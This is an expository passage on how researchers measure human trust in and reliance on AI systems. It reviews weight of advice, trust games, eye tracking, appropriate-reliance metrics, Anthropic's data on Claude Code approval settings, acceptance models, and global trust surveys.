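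Such a score records the outcome of trust, and it is hard to infer trust itself from it. In the 1995 model, a person acts when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives, so her choice shows only which was greater. On the invented scale from 0 to 10, a user who lets the agent buy groceries at a perceived risk of 3 has trust above 3. If she refuses to let it place the wedding order, at a perceived risk of 8, her trust is no higher than 8. A researcher could narrow this range by asking her to let the agent place orders of $200, $500 and $1,000 in turn until she refused. As with questionnaires, comparing her with another user would require asking both how risky each sum seemed.

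### What the common measures record

When the answer to a question is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her own estimate towards the AI's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a user thinks her old keyboard will sell for $100, the agent suggests $140, and she settles on $130. She moved $30 of the $40 towards the agent's suggestion, so the weight she gave its advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. Logg and her co-authors used this measure when they found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person.

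The weight depends on the user's opinion of her own accuracy as well as the agent's. If both make independent errors that average out to zero, her best weight is V/(V + A), where V is the variance of her errors and A is the variance of the agent's. A weight of 0.75 is right if her errors have three times the variance of the agent's. A keyboard dealer who trusts the agent just as much should give it less weight, because her own errors vary less. Small changes can also produce extreme weights when the user's first estimate is close to the agent's. If the agent had suggested $102 and the user had moved from $100 to $104, the weight would be 2.

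A trust game measures trust by how much money a person sends to another player. Suppose a person has $10 and sends $6 to an AI player, the researcher triles it to $18, and the AI returns half. The person ends up with $13, but would have had only $4 if the AI had returned nothing. Sending money pays off only if the AI returns more than a third of the tripled amount, so the person is vulnerable to what it does. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) advise against using such games to measure trust in AI. They cite criticism that the games don't separate trust from altruism or from a dislike of betrayal, and that the results are unstable. It is also unclear what altruism towards a program would be, unless the player imagines that somebody else keeps the money.

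Delegation means letting the AI decide or act. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants delegated when they let the statistical model's forecasts determine their bonus. Delegation comes closest to what a user does with an AI agent, but trust is only one reason to delegate. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, let people choose whether to use automation while they managed a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships. Like the operators in Lee and Moray's simulated plant, they used it more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in themselves. Their choice also depended on how hard the work seemed.

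Researchers can also measure how much people check the AI's output, by counting how often they open its sources or by tracking their eye movements. The four measures expose people to different losses, and each can change for reasons unrelated to trust.

| Measure | What the person can lose | What else can make her seem trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | Accuracy, and money if accuracy earns a bonus | Little confidence in her own estimate |
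| Money sent in a trust game | The money she sends | Generosity, or a taste for gambling |
| Delegation | Whatever depends on the decision | Too much other work |
| Checking, counted in reverse | Whatever a missed mistake costs | Tiredness or distraction |

Some researchers have looked for bodily signs of trust, reasoning that people who trust a system feel less stress. In the studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, neither heart rate variability nor the skin's electrical conductance was related to trust.

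### Experiments with little to lose

All of these measures need a real possibility of loss, which many experiments lack. Vereschak and colleagues reviewed 83 papers on trust in AI that helps people make decisions, and found 12 studies with no element of vulnerability. Only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies had real stakes. Twelve of those 20 involved money, but eight of the twelve only offered a bonus, so participants could not lose money for poor decisions. Three other studies made people wait a few seconds after each wrong decision.

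Virtual stakes were much more common. In 48 of the quantitative studies, participants could lose game points, crash a simulated car or endanger imaginary people. Vereschak and colleagues think people might behave realistically if a simulation is immersive enough. But participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at only 1.5 out of 7.

Vereschak and colleagues argue that an experiment without vulnerability measures confidence instead of trust. The 1995 model also suggests that if the perceived risk is almost zero, nearly everyone's trust exceeds it, so trusting and wary participants will both follow the AI. The researcher may then find no link between trust and reliance, even if the link would be strong with a month's rent at stake.

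Higher stakes also cause problems. According to research that Vereschak and colleagues cite, people may ignore a small bonus, while a very large one can create enough pressure to harm their motivation. Ethics boards also would not let researchers risk money that participants need for essentials such as rent.

### Reported trust and actual reliance

People who report more trust in a machine rely on it only slightly more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people. A similar review in Patton's dissertation lists 25 such correlations, with an average of 0.15.

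At that level, differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in reliance. If a researcher picked two users at random and guessed that the more trusting one relied more on the machine, the guess would be right only about 55% of the time. Reliance is therefore a poor substitute for asking people about trust, although Patton finds that researchers often use it that way.

The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a study of only six people. With so few participants, a correlation of 0.71 is consistent with anything from a weak negative relationship to an almost perfect positive one. Another correlation from the same six people was −0.16.

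Part of the variation may come from treating different kinds of reliance as one. A person can rely on an alarm by acting when it sounds or by carrying on when it is silent. One study in Patton's list, with 98 participants, found correlations of −0.22 and −0.03 between trust and responding to alarms, and of 0.20 and 0.13 between trust and relying on silence. The differences are small, but the two kinds of reliance expose people to different losses. A user who trusts her bank's fraud detector risks a wasted phone call when she responds to a warning, but she could lose much more if the detector misses a fraud.

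Imperfect measurement also makes the link between trust and reliance look weaker than it is. An observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(a × b), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, but a short experiment measures people's usual reliance with a reliability of only 0.4. The multiplier is then 0.6, so an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of 0.25. That would still leave about 94% of the variation in reliance unexplained.

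These results do not refute the 1995 model, in which behaviour depends on perceived risk as well as trust. The most popular questionnaires also mainly measure beliefs that cause trust, rather than trust itself, so many studies probably compared those beliefs with behaviour that can have other motives. A fairer test would measure willingness to be vulnerable, involve a real stake and record how large each participant thought the risk was.

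Trust and reliance tend to move together when the machine changes. Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable raised both, though it raised trust ratings twice as fast as reliance. This is consistent with the low correlation across people. For example, two users may both delegate more after their agent improves, while the more trusting one still delegates less than the other because she enjoys shopping.

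"Twice as fast" compares a rating with a rate of use, so it depends on the choice of common scale. Still, it suggests that a developer who improves an agent and then surveys its users may overestimate how much their behaviour will change.

### Looking and checking

Eye tracking lets researchers see when people check a machine without interrupting them to ask. If monitoring falls as trust rises, people who trust a machine more should look at it less.

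*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which people supervised an automated task. Those who reported more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less often. Trust based on its process or purpose, the other two categories in Lee and See's scheme, showed no such link. This seems reasonable, since people can tell from a gauge whether a machine is working but can learn little from it about what the designers wanted.

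In Patton's review, the average correlation between trust and monitoring is −0.14. In one of the studies, participants had to click for more information, and those who trusted the automation more also clicked more. Patton leaves this study out because clicking and reading take more effort than glancing, and the average correlation then strengthens to −0.31. But this average comes from only three correlations in two studies, with 35 and 6 participants, so it is a very rough estimate.

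The excluded study also matters for AI agents, because users usually check an agent's work by opening a page and reading it. Someone who opens the agent's list of florists may be looking for mistakes, or may think the list is good and want to use it.

People also monitor automation less when they are busy. Patton describes a study by Zhang and Yang in which participants with more to do spent less time looking at the automated task, although their trust had not changed. In another study, by Karpinsky and colleagues, participants looked at the automated task less as their workload increased, even though they also trusted it less. A researcher who treated less monitoring as a sign of more trust would have concluded that their trust had risen.

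What people look at also matters. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust across manual* (2025) found that drivers with higher trust looked longer and more often at displays inside the car, especially during automated driving and when control passed between the car and the driver. They were also quicker to look at a tablet. The researchers suggest that very high trust may draw attention away from the displays that drivers most need to monitor, in which case more looking at screens would go with less supervision of the car.

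Eye movements may be useful evidence of how someone reached a decision. If a person monitoring drones accepts a correct warning from an AI, her answer does not show whether she checked it properly or just agreed. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a model that uses gaze to estimate how much people rely on AI in such a task. The model estimates reliance rather than trust, and a person who checks nothing could be bored instead of trusting the AI.

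### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Laboratory studies also give people little time to get used to a system. More than a third of the papers that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed describe studies lasting an hour or less, with about 35 minutes of interaction. Companies that sell AI agents can observe their customers for months.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

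Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a "steady accumulation of trust". But interruptions also rose, which would suggest that trust had fallen if researchers counted interruptions as monitoring and treated more monitoring as less trust. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

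The interruption rate could have risen from 5% to 9% without users becoming more watchful, because there may have been more unsupervised work to interrupt. Suppose that users interrupt only when automatic approval is on, and then in a quarter of turns. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, automatic approval in 20% of sessions gives an overall interruption rate of 5%, and automatic approval in 40% gives 10%. This is a simplification, since real users must sometimes interrupt in other sessions too.

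Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users stopped the agent to provide missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%. Some users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, and a researcher can infer almost nothing about trust from those interruptions.

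The default setting is another possible explanation for the rise in automatic approval, as Anthropic acknowledges. Everyone starts with manual approval, so a user who wanted automatic approval from the first day but took a month to find the setting will appear to have become more trusting.

Another is selection, since the people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Suppose that 100 people begin using the agent, of whom 20 always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 15 of the first group and 20 of the second are still using it after 750 sessions, the rate of automatic approval rises from 20% to 43% (15 out of 35), even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

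Selection effects could be strong in Anthropic's comparison. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such people probably include many professional programmers who particularly need an agent that works without constant approval.

Users may also switch to automatic approval because they are tired of approving actions. Anthropic reports in a later study that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an approval rate of 93%. A rate that high could come from careful users of a good agent or from users who click without reading. Users who already click without reading give up very little protection when they switch, and may do so only to avoid the clicking.

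Lower stakes could have the same effect. Programmers may let the agent work alone because they know they can test and review its code before release and undo any damage. In the 1995 model, this would be a fall in perceived risk. Anthropic notes that supervision may change more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

To separate these explanations, Anthropic could follow the same people over time and assign the default setting at random. It could also ask them how willing they are to depend on the agent for a particular task. If their answers stayed the same while automatic approval rose, trust would be an unlikely cause.

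Anthropic concludes that rules requiring human approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The data support the claim about friction better than the claim about safety. They show that experienced users prefer a different kind of supervision, but they don't show whether those users catch as many harmful actions as they would if they had to approve every action.

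There is better evidence that some people give the agent more freedom because it has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so the result calls for some caution, but if the improvement was real, the staff were right to intervene less.

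### Calibration

Whether people should rely more on a system is more important than whether they do. Calibration is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how well it performs. A user who expects her agent to get 90% of orders right is well calibrated if it does, and badly calibrated if it gets 60% or 99% right.

It is easy to check whether trust is appropriate when trust is an expectation expressed as a percentage, but harder when trust is willingness to be vulnerable. Vereschak and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether a 3 or a 4 on a rating scale is the appropriate level of trust in a particular system. The right amount of willingness also depends on the stakes. An agent that is right 99% of the time may be good enough to order coffee but not to file a tax return.

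Patton describes a common idea that people will use a system at the best rate if their trust matches its reliability. Some people do follow a machine about as often as it is right, so they follow one that is 80% accurate in about 80% of cases. Psychologists call this probability matching. But it is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell good advice from bad. She will accept right advice in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and reject wrong advice in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If each question has two possible answers, she will be right 68% of the time, but she would be right 80% of the time if she always followed the machine.

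More often, according to Patton, people underestimate how accurate automation is. They respond to differences in accuracy, but when they work with a machine, the pair often does no better than the machine would alone. To do better, the person has to know which advice to reject, and she cannot work that out just from knowing how accurate the machine is overall.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it and found three main approaches. Ten studies compared people's final decisions with the AI's advice, counting accepted bad advice as over-reliance and rejected good advice as under-reliance. Another ten also took into account what people had decided before they saw the advice. The remaining two measured whether the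 AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision.

A person may agree with the AI without relying on it, so the second approach includes only cases where her first answer differs from the AI's advice. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong first answers that she corrects after receiving correct advice. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of right first answers that she keeps despite incorrect advice.

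Suppose a user answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 60 right on her own. An AI that is right 80% of the time then advises her, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. The AI gives good advice on 32 of her 40 wrong answers and bad advice on 12 of her 60 right answers. They agree on the other 56 questions, and she keeps her answer.

She changes her mind in 24 of the 32 cases where the advice is good, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. She resists 6 of the 12 pieces of bad advice, which gives a relative self-reliance of 50%. The table compares her with one user who never changes an answer and another who always follows the AI.

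| User | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Final answers correct | Final answers matching the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 of 32 | 12 of 12 | 60 | 56 |
| Always follows the AI | 32 of 32 | 0 of 12 | 80 | 100 |
| Chooses when to follow it | 24 of 32 | 6 of 12 | 78 | 86 |

The user who never follows the AI still matches it on 56 questions, so a simple count of agreements would greatly overstate her reliance. The user who chooses does slightly worse than the one who always follows. The AI is right in 32 of the 44 cases (73%) where she and the AI disagree, and she isn't quite good enough at spotting the exceptions. If she spotted them all, she would get 92 questions right.

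The two percentages need to be read together. Someone who changed her answer at random in a fraction s of disagreements would score about s on relative AI reliance and 1 − s on relative self-reliance, totalling 100%. This user's total is 125%, so she can tell good advice from bad to some extent, even though her final score is below the AI's.

Researchers do not agree on the formulas. If over-reliance is the share of all bad advice that a user ends up agreeing with, hers is 14 out of 20, or 70%, which includes the 8 questions that she and the AI both got wrong from the start. Another formula, which Raees and Papangelis list, divides the number of right answers that she changed to wrong ones by the number of disagreements, which gives 6 out of 44, or 14%. A reader who compared two studies without checking their formulas could mistake this gap for a large difference between the participants.

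In the 22 studies, appropriate reliance improved when people got a second opinion or were made to think before accepting the AI's advice. Explanations based on examples or on the features behind a prediction had no clear effect, and neither did showing how uncertain the AI was.

Measuring appropriate reliance may change how people behave. Twenty of the 22 studies used a procedure with more than one step, in which people usually decided before they saw the advice. This encourages them to think for themselves, and Dzindolet and colleagues found too little reliance when participants recorded their own decision first. In everyday use, an AI agent seldom asks its user to choose before it makes a recommendation, so these studies may understate how often people accept bad advice there.

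The studies also provide little evidence about experts or open-ended work. Twenty recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed set of answers, whereas much generative AI output has no single correct version. For example, two florists may both be good choices for a wedding, and the user may reasonably prefer the one the agent ranked second. Raees and Papangelis call for new measures for such output.

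They also argue that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Appropriate reliance does not reveal trust either, because a user could score perfectly on both measures by working out every answer again herself, without being willing to depend on the AI for anything. If a developer put deliberate mistakes in an agent's orders to see who caught them, a user who trusted the agent enough to stop checking would miss them all.

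## How far trust predicts acceptance and use

The developer of a shopping agent usually wants to know whether people will use the agent at all before asking whether they rely on it appropriately. Researchers had a model for predicting the use of new technology long before they studied trust in AI, and later added trust to that model.

### The technology acceptance model

In the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989, two beliefs determine whether a person intends to use a technology. Perceived usefulness is how much she thinks it would improve her performance, and perceived ease of use is how little effort she thinks it would take. Ease of use also makes a technology seem more useful, since a feature can't help her if she can't work out how to use it. Later versions added her attitude towards using the technology, the expectations of people around her, and enjoyment.

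The original model leaves out what the person could lose. This matters little for a word processor, but customers who fear for their money may avoid a bank's website even if it is useful and easy to use. Researchers therefore added trust when they studied online banking and shopping. They usually placed it between the two original beliefs, so that ease of use raises trust, and trust raises perceived usefulness because an online shop is useful only to someone who expects it to deliver.

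The extended acceptance model, in which users find a system useful because they trust it, fits badly with the 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, in which beliefs about ability are a cause of trust. A user who thinks her agent finds good prices will call it useful, and Mayer and colleagues would expect that belief to increase her trust. Both models may be right, but the choice between them affects how important trust appears to be.

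### Voice assistants and smart devices

In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, Choung, David and Ross (2022) applied the extended model to AI in two surveys. In late 2020, they asked 312 American students about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which 96% of the students had used. In April 2021, they asked 640 US adults, with quotas for gender, age and race, about smart technologies in general. In the second survey, the answers about trust fell into two groups: human-like trust, which covers benevolence and integrity ("Smart technologies care about our well-being"), and functionality trust, which covers competence ("Smart technologies are dependable").

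Choung and colleagues used path analysis, which estimates the strength of each arrow in a diagram of causes while holding the other causes constant. Among students who found a voice assistant equally easy to use, those who scored one point higher on trust rated it about 0.39 points more useful. Each extra point of usefulness went with a 0.20-point higher intention to use the assistant. The part of trust's effect on intention that runs through usefulness alone is therefore 0.39 × 0.20 ≈ 0.08 points.

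Trust can also affect intention through attitude (0.23 × 0.62 = 0.14), or through usefulness and then attitude (0.39 × 0.42 × 0.62 = 0.10). The three routes add up to a total effect of 0.32.

| Route from trust to intention | Trust in voice assistants | Human-like trust in smart technologies | Functionality trust in smart technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through usefulness | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
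| Through attitude | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Through usefulness, then attitude | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The last column adds up to 0.41 because of rounding. The article prints 0.03 instead of 0.10 for the longest route in the student survey. This must be a misprint, because the confidence interval beside it runs from 0.06 to 0.16. Ease of use had a larger total effect than trust in both surveys, 0.63 among the students and 0.71 among the adults.

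Choung and colleagues conclude that functionality trust had a greater total effect than human-like trust. They describe their coefficients as standardised, or measured in standard deviations, but the correlations and spreads they report suggest that the coefficients are in raw rating-scale points. Converted to standard deviations, the total effects are about 0.26 for the students, 0.35 for human-like trust and 0.37 for functionality trust. The last two are nearly equal, so the study gives developers little reason to think that competence matters more than good intentions.

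### What the total effects depend on

Choung and colleagues' diagram connects its five variables with nine arrows, one for every pair except trust and intention. Their test of how well the diagram fits the data is therefore a test of whether it needs a direct arrow from trust to intention.

Among the students, they did not (p = 0.58). Among the adults, the test was significant for both kinds of trust (p = 0.03), which is some evidence of a direct link. Choung and colleagues point out that this test is very sensitive in large samples, and the link seems small. The correlations they report imply a direct effect of about 0.06 for functionality trust and −0.06 for human-like trust. Most of the association between trust and intention therefore runs through usefulness and attitude, or at least overlaps with them.

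The comparison with ease of use is less reliable. The diagram shows no causes of ease of use, so the total effect of ease of use includes everything it shares with trust, and the effect of trust includes only what remains. In the adult survey, intention correlated at 0.66 with ease of use and 0.65 with functionality trust. If Choung and colleagues had placed trust before ease of use in the diagram, trust would have looked about as important.

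If usefulness affected trust instead of the reverse, as the 1995 model suggests, trust could affect intention only through attitude. Its total effect on intention would then fall from 0.32 to 0.14 among the students and from 0.42 to 0.20 for functionality trust among the adults. Both versions of the model would fit the data equally well, so it is impossible to tell from these data which is right. Choung and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causes and that another study supported the opposite direction.

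Both surveys also recorded people's intentions, not whether they went on to depend on AI. In the adult survey, intention correlated with attitude at 0.85, so people may have treated the two sets of questions as nearly the same. The trust items covered beliefs, such as whether smart technologies are reliable or personal data is safe, but not willingness to be vulnerable. Choung and colleagues note that consumer products carry fairly low risks, so people might answer differently about an agent with access to their bank cards.

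### Pooled evidence on acceptance

Research on online services shows a similar link between trust and intention. Across 272 samples of people who used online shops, banks or health services, trust in the technology was closely related to trust in its provider. Either one predicts intention about equally well when a model includes it alone, but trust in the technology is the stronger predictor when a model includes both. This supports distinguishing a user's trust in her agent from her trust in its developer, although these studies also mostly counted beliefs as trust.

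Two recent meta-analyses examine acceptance itself by comparing how people respond to an AI and to a human doing the same job. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effects from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. People responded slightly less favourably to the AI (d = −0.15). If one person who had judged the AI and one who had judged the human were picked at random, the one who had judged the AI would have responded more favourably about 46% of the time.

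Results varied widely between studies around this average. Acceptance was higher when people learned that the AI was more capable than humans at the task (by 0.48 standard deviations), and lower when the AI acted by itself instead of giving advice (by 0.34). It was also lower when the task involved moral judgement or sensitive personal information. An agent that buys things and reads its owner's mail has two of these disadvantages, because it acts by itself and handles sensitive personal information. In the 1995 model, though, such features could reduce acceptance by raising perceived risk, without lowering trust.

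Li and colleagues found no significant difference in a simple comparison between acceptance measured as attitudes and acceptance measured as behaviour. When they controlled for the studies' other features, acceptance was 0.27 standard deviations lower for behaviour. A developer that relies on favourable opinions may therefore overestimate how many people will use its system. But "behaviour" here includes choices in imagined situations, and only 7 of the 287 effects came from real-world settings.

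*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which combines 440 effects from about 76,000 participants, reports a similar average (d = −0.21). Resistance was strongest towards robots and other AI with a body, weaker in more realistic studies, and close to zero in the most recent years. Li and colleagues also found acceptance rose over time.

Li and colleagues did not include trust among their predictors, so their results don't show that people have come to trust AI more. People may have become more accepting because AI has improved, because they are used to it, or because their friends use it. People with a small preference for humans may also still use AI. For example, someone may prefer a human accountant but use a chatbot because it costs less.

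### Trust among people who use AI for emotional support

Asking a chatbot for help with a personal crisis involves more vulnerability than asking Alexa for the weather. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in the United States and six European countries who had used AI chatbots for emotional support. Unlike Choung and colleagues, they modelled a direct effect of trust on use. Their model also included perceived benefits, their version of usefulness, with no effect between trust and perceived benefits in either direction.

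Benefits (standardised coefficient 0.48) and trust (0.35) both predicted how often people said they used a chatbot for support. So trust can be directly linked to use even after accounting for benefits, at least where people disclose private matters.

Trust did not significantly predict chatbot use among people aged 45 and over, people without a college degree, or people who rated their own social status as low. Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that these groups use chatbots for their practical benefits, such as availability at any hour, rather than because they trust them. The researchers treat the result for social status as tentative.

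The conclusion may also be too strong for the other two groups. Trust and perceived benefits were closely related, so their effects are hard to separate.

| Group | Coefficient for trust | Coefficient for benefits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1.15 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Aged 45 and over | 0.17 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| No college degree | 0.08 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
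| Undergraduate degree | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| Postgraduate or professional degree | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.21 |

These coefficients are not standardised, so they can exceed 1. Where the trust coefficient is low, the benefits coefficient is high, and their sum changes much less than either. Older users may really care less about trust. Alternatively, those who trust a chatbot may also be the ones who find it beneficial, in which case the model could assign most of the shared effect to benefits.

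The analysis also leaves out the people for whom trust may matter most, those who avoid AI because they don't trust it. Of the 4,641 people who gave valid answers, it covers only the 29% who had used AI for emotional support, so someone who never told a chatbot about her divorce because she feared a leak would be excluded. Leaving out such people probably makes the link between trust and use look weaker than it is in the whole population. However, people reported both their trust and their use in the same survey, and regular users may have come to trust the chatbot because they use it.

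### Trust and use around the world

The largest comparison of trust and use is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. These questions are closer to the 1995 definition of trust than those in most questionnaires.

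46% of respondents were willing to trust AI, but 66% used it on purpose at least every few months. So at least 20% of respondents, or three in ten users, used AI without being willing to trust it. The gap was wider among students, 83% of whom used AI in their studies while 53% trusted it there.

People who trusted AI more tended to use it more (r = 0.48). Trust correlated more strongly with acceptance (r = 0.70), which meant approving of the use of AI. People can approve of AI in hospitals without using any themselves, or use a chatbot every day while disapproving of AI's effects on society. In Patton's review, the average correlation between trust and reliance was only 0.15 in experiments that observed what people did with a machine. The three figures come from different kinds of research, but they suggest that trust predicts approval of AI better than use of it.

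Even 0.48 may overstate how much trust affects use within one country. In emerging economies, 57% of people trusted AI and 80% used it, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Anything that makes both trust and use higher in an emerging economy such as Nigeria than in an advanced one such as Finland, such as a younger population or more training in AI, will strengthen the correlation across the whole sample.

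Earlier data from 17 of the countries show how trust and use changed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Are willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Are worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Use AI at work (employees) | 54% | 67% |

Use rose while both the belief and the willingness fell. This doesn't contradict the positive correlation between trust and use. Suppose 52 out of 100 people trust AI in the first year, and 65% of them use it, compared with 42% of the other 48. That makes 54 users. Two years later, only 43 trust it, but 82% of them use it, compared with 56% of the other 57. That makes 67 users. People who trust AI are more likely to use it in both years, but something other than trust has made both groups more likely to use it.

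Gillespie and colleagues think that trust fell because people learned about AI's limitations, such as false statements, by using it more. This is plausible and would mean that use affected trust. But they surveyed separate samples in the two years, so they could not tell whether individuals had lost trust. The survey also predates Dots and Muse, so its results may not apply to agents that act on people's behalf.

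### Why people use AI they do not trust

Usefulness is the most obvious reason. In the global survey, nearly three quarters of respondents had experienced or seen benefits from AI. While 65% thought AI systems were technically able to give accurate results and a helpful service, only 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethical. A user can doubt that a chatbot protects her data and still think it writes a good cover letter.

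A lack of usefulness also explains non-use better than distrust does. Among the 27% of employees who never used AI at work, 58% said it was not helpful or required for their job, while 12% said they didn't trust it. Distrust therefore kept about 3% of all employees from using AI, if their own explanations are right. In some wealthy countries, including the United States, a larger share of non-users (15 to 20%) gave distrust as a reason.

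Some people use AI because of their employer or their colleagues. Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use it. Employees used AI more often where their organisation had an AI strategy and encouraged its use. Mayer and colleagues would call this cooperation. But direct orders are probably not the main cause, because 70% of employees using AI used free public tools, while only 42% used tools from their employer.

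Others have no good alternative. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may replace professional care for people who cannot afford it. They did not measure whether users had other options, but someone who is awake at three in the morning and can't pay for a therapist may use a chatbot despite doubting it, because no one else is available.

Many people also use AI without knowing it. In the global survey, 90% of people used social media, but half of all respondents did not know that it involves AI. In Luhmann's terms, these people have confidence in the system but do not trust it.

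People can use AI often with little trust in it when the stakes are low. Someone who asks a chatbot for dinner ideas every day counts as a daily user in a survey, but when asked whether she trusts AI in general, she may think of trusting it with questions about her medication and say no.

People who check an AI's work can use it a great deal without being willing to depend on it. Suppose that a user takes 20 minutes to write an email and 3 minutes to check an agent's draft, and that she writes the email herself whenever the draft is bad. If a share p of the drafts is good, each email takes her 3 + 20(1 − p) minutes on average, which is less than 20 minutes whenever p is above 15%. She would therefore save time even with an agent that usually failed, if she caught every bad draft.

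Two thirds of employees who used AI had at some point relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. Checking the output can therefore explain only part of why people use AI they don't trust.

Trust may affect how people use AI more than how often they use it. Gillespie and colleagues modelled both among employees whose organisations used AI. With the other predictors held constant, employees who trusted AI more used it only slightly more often (coefficient 0.05) but engaged with it less critically (−0.24). Critical engagement includes verifying the output and considering the tool's limitations.

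The figure of 0.05 probably understates the effect of trust on use. The strongest predictor was AI literacy (0.46), which includes people's confidence that they can use AI effectively. Using AI builds that confidence, so holding it constant may remove part of the effect of trust. The unadjusted correlation between trust and frequency of use at work was 0.46, which is probably too high because it doesn't account for other influences on use. The link between trust and checking is easier to interpret because it fits the 1995 model. A developer that measures success only by how often people open its agent would miss differences in checking, since a user who reads every draft and one who reads none may open it equally often.
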